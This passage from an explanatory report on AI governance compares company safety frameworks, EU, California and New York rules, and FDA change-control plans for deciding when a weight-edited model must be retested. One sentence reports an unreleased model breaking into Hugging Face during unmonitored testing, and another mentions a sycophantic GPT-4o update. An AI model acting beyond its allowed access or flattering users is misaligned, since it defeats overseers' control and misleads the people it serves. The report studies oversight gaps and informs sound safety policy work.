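The last entry takes the most work. The edit won't work on a new model, whose weights have different values and often a different arrangement. The developer can still pass on the examples of good replies, the target tests and the explanation of the cause, if anyone has found it. The owner should check whether any training data contains replies from the unedited model, and whether a training run that has already started needs a correction. When the new model is ready, the owner runs the medicine tests on it before anyone edits it. If the model passes, the company can close the record.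 If it praises the user who stopped their tablets, the owner needs to make a new edit and open a new record for it.

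## When rules require a changed model to be tested again

The developer of the medicine edit has so far run every test voluntarily. The largest AI companies have published rules on when they will reassess a changed model, and the EU, California and New York have relevant laws. Almost none of these rules would require a full new assessment after a small weight edit. They are mainly meant to catch models that have become able to help someone cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, so they don't cover regressions in ordinary medical advice.

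### What the companies have promised

Anthropic used to have a retesting trigger based on compute, the amount of calculation used in training. From October 2024, its policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute" or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. The interval had previously been three months. Anthropic (2026) explains that it lengthened the interval to avoid rushed work, after one round of tests finished three days late and benefited from the extra time.

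Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not include the compute trigger in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and was still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). The company now publishes a risk report on all its public models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The medicine edit wouldn't qualify, so the edited model might first appear in a report months after its release, probably grouped with similar models. If Anthropic noticed that an edit had weakened a safeguard described in the last report, it would generally disclose this in the next one.

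Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026), Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. For later versions, it does a quicker check after a "post-training run", based on measures such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. A full assessment follows only if the model has gained meaningful capability and the gain could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. The quick check would probably cover a medicine edit made by fine-tuning, but it is unclear whether rewriting one matrix with ROME counts as a post-training run.

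Google's two conditions also leave a gap, because an edit that makes a model stop refusing dangerous requests adds no capability and so doesn't meet the first condition. Google can still revise its assessment of the safeguards if monitoring after release reveals the problem. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, mainly criticises Google for relying on its own judgement with little external accountability.

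Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) applies to new or updated deployments that have "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. One example is an incremental update with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". An unexpected increase can only be discovered by testing, so OpenAI can apply the framework to such updates only if it runs some tests on every update.

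According to a footnote, fine-tuned versions of a model below the "High" danger level ordinarily need no further safety measures. That exemption doesn't cover Astra, which reached the higher "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* of September 2026. Even so, changing Astra's replies about medicine would be unlikely to bring it to a new threshold.

OpenAI is rewriting this framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Any trigger that depends on a developer's forecast can fail the same way.

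OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its more capable models, which adds about 20% to the computing needed. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company also argues for safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Both measures depend on the kind of training, regardless of the effect the developer expects. They would apply to a medicine edit made to such a model by rewarding good replies, but apparently not to one made with ROME, even though it could do just as much damage.

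### What the laws add

The EU does have a compute threshold, but it determines who is responsible for a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of the compute at which the law presumes that a model belongs to the relevant class. For models with "systemic risk", the class with the strictest duties, that is a third of 10²⁵ calculations.

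For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the amount of training text. If the original developer trained on 10 trillion tokens, another company would have to train on about 3.3 trillion more to become the provider. A medicine edit might use 3 million tokens, about a millionth of that. When the original developer makes the edit, the Commission treats it as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer's existing duties continue but the edit doesn't create a new model with new duties.

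The EU's code of practice for these models, also from July 2025, comes closer to a retesting rule. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, describes how the company applies the code. OpenAI will update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined", for instance because further training has materially changed the model's capabilities. Every six months, it also considers whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but sees no need if their capabilities haven't materially changed. Separately, it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model.

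Only those lighter tests are likely to apply to the medicine edit, and they test for other dangers. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over a model. It gives more than 50 deaths in a single incident as an example of severe harm. Harm to patients in separate conversations probably wouldn't count as severe, however many patients were harmed.

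California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define the phrase, but large developers must explain in their own frameworks how they apply it. OpenAI's framework also serves this purpose, but it doesn't specify a score or number of changed answers at which a modification becomes substantial. As amended, New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach, so it is likely to be unclear there too whether an edited model counts as substantially modified.

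The laws resemble the company policies partly because lawmakers borrowed from them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules.

| Rule | Main trigger | What the medicine edit would probably require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Time, or a much more capable model | Coverage in the next regular report |
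| Google, April 2026 | A post-training run, then a gain in capability | A quick check, if the edit is fine-tuning |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A plausible new capability threshold | Nothing |
| EU guidelines, July 2025 | A third of the original compute, for another company's model | Nothing new |
| EU code, as OpenAI applies it, May 2026 | The case for accepting the risks no longer holds | Perhaps lighter tests |
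| California, January 2026 | A "substantially modified" model | Nothing, unless the developer judges the edit substantial |

### How a medical device maker gets changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure better suited to small edits. The maker of a medical device normally has to seek a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For AI software, this could mean a new review for many rounds of retraining. The maker can instead include a predetermined change control plan when it submits the device for review. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes described in it without another submission, provided it follows the plan.

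The FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI devices, from December 2024, sets out three parts. Suppose the chat model were a regulated device for answering patients' questions about their medicines. Its plan might contain the following:

| Part of the plan | Entry for the medicine edit |
| --- | --- |
| Description of modifications | Correct replies that praise users for stopping a prescribed medicine on their own initiative. Change only the weights in named layers. Keep the device's purpose and intended users the same. |
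| Modification protocol | How to collect training conversations and keep test conversations separate; the editing method and its greatest permitted strength; the tests and pass marks; how to release the update, inform users and roll back |
| Impact assessment | The expected benefit; the risks, such as telling a user with a swollen face to keep taking a tablet; the test that controls each risk; the combined effect of this and other planned changes |

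The FDA expects the first part to describe specific changes that the maker can test, so "improve the safety of the model's advice" would be too vague. In the impact assessment, the maker compares the device with and without each change, much as a tester compares the edited and unedited models.

When the fault appears, the developer makes the edit and runs the agreed tests. If the edited model passes, the developer records the results and releases it without waiting for the FDA. If it gives even one bad reply in the 300 swollen-face conversations, it fails and the developer can't release it under the plan. Allowing two bad replies would change the plan, which would generally need a new review.

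Suppose the model also starts to praise users for doubling their dose. That fault isn't in the description, so the plan doesn't authorise an edit for it, even if the same method would work. This is the procedure's main weakness for safety edits, since developers often learn of a fault only after release. They could describe a wider class of faults, such as "replies that encourage users to change a prescribed dose", but the wider the class, the harder it is to choose tests in advance that cover every edit in it.

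The device has a limited purpose, so its maker can list most of the ways an edit might hurt patients. Nobody can do this for a general chat model, which may write code, translate contracts and comfort grieving people. A plan for such a model would have to include broad tests of behaviour unrelated to the edit, and an edit could pass them and still do damage elsewhere.

The FDA also usually lets a device maker fix a security hole without a new submission if the fix has no other effect on the device. Many code patches can meet that condition, but weight edits hardly ever can.

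### Behaviour or compute as the trigger

The case for a trigger based on behaviour is that the compute used for an edit is a poor guide to its effects. Changing a single weight badly damaged one of the clinical networks, and narrow training on insecure code had broad effects on GPT-4o. Triggers based on capability can miss regressions because they are designed to catch dangerous new abilities, whereas a regression is often the loss of desirable behaviour, such as refusing to help with a poisoning.

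A behaviour trigger could use the same comparison as the final run. Suppose the developer runs the unedited model twice on 5,000 safety tests, and 125 replies change from acceptable to unacceptable by chance. A harmless edit would rarely produce more than about 160 such changes, so a rule could require a full assessment above that number. The rule would also need limits for separate categories, since 20 lost refusals about poisons would be too few to stand out in the total.

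Compute has practical advantages as a trigger, though. A company can calculate it before making a change, and a regulator can check it against the company's records. A behaviour trigger depends on the choice of tests, and a developer who wants to avoid a full assessment can choose tests that the edit is unlikely to affect. Tests chosen in good faith can also miss faults. For example, a trigger based on OpenAI's release tests would not have caught the sycophancy of the withdrawn GPT-4o update.

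The strongest objection to testing every edit in full is that it would delay urgent fixes. Running the medicine suite takes only hours, but a full assessment can involve expert attackers, outside reviewers and laboratory studies. Anthropic, for example, asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days. If a law required a 30-day review before every release, the medicine fault would produce about 3,000 more dangerous replies during the wait, at the earlier rate of 100 a day.

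If such a law covered only changes to the weights, it could also push developers towards worse remedies. A company in a hurry would change the system prompt instead, and a single line in a prompt can cause a regression, as happened when Anthropic added an instruction to keep messages short. The trigger for retesting should therefore be a change in the behaviour of the whole product, however the developer causes it.

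The objection is much weaker if every edit gets a short, fixed set of tests, with a full assessment only when those tests show unexpected changes. Google already does this for capabilities and could add tests for lost refusals and other regressions. An approved plan would save more time, because the developer and the regulator would agree on the tests and pass marks before an emergency.

For a fault that no plan covers, a rule could let the developer release the edit to a small share of users once it passed the short tests, and set a deadline for the full assessment. If the edit failed that assessment, the developer would have to withdraw it and block the original fault another way, such as with an output filter.
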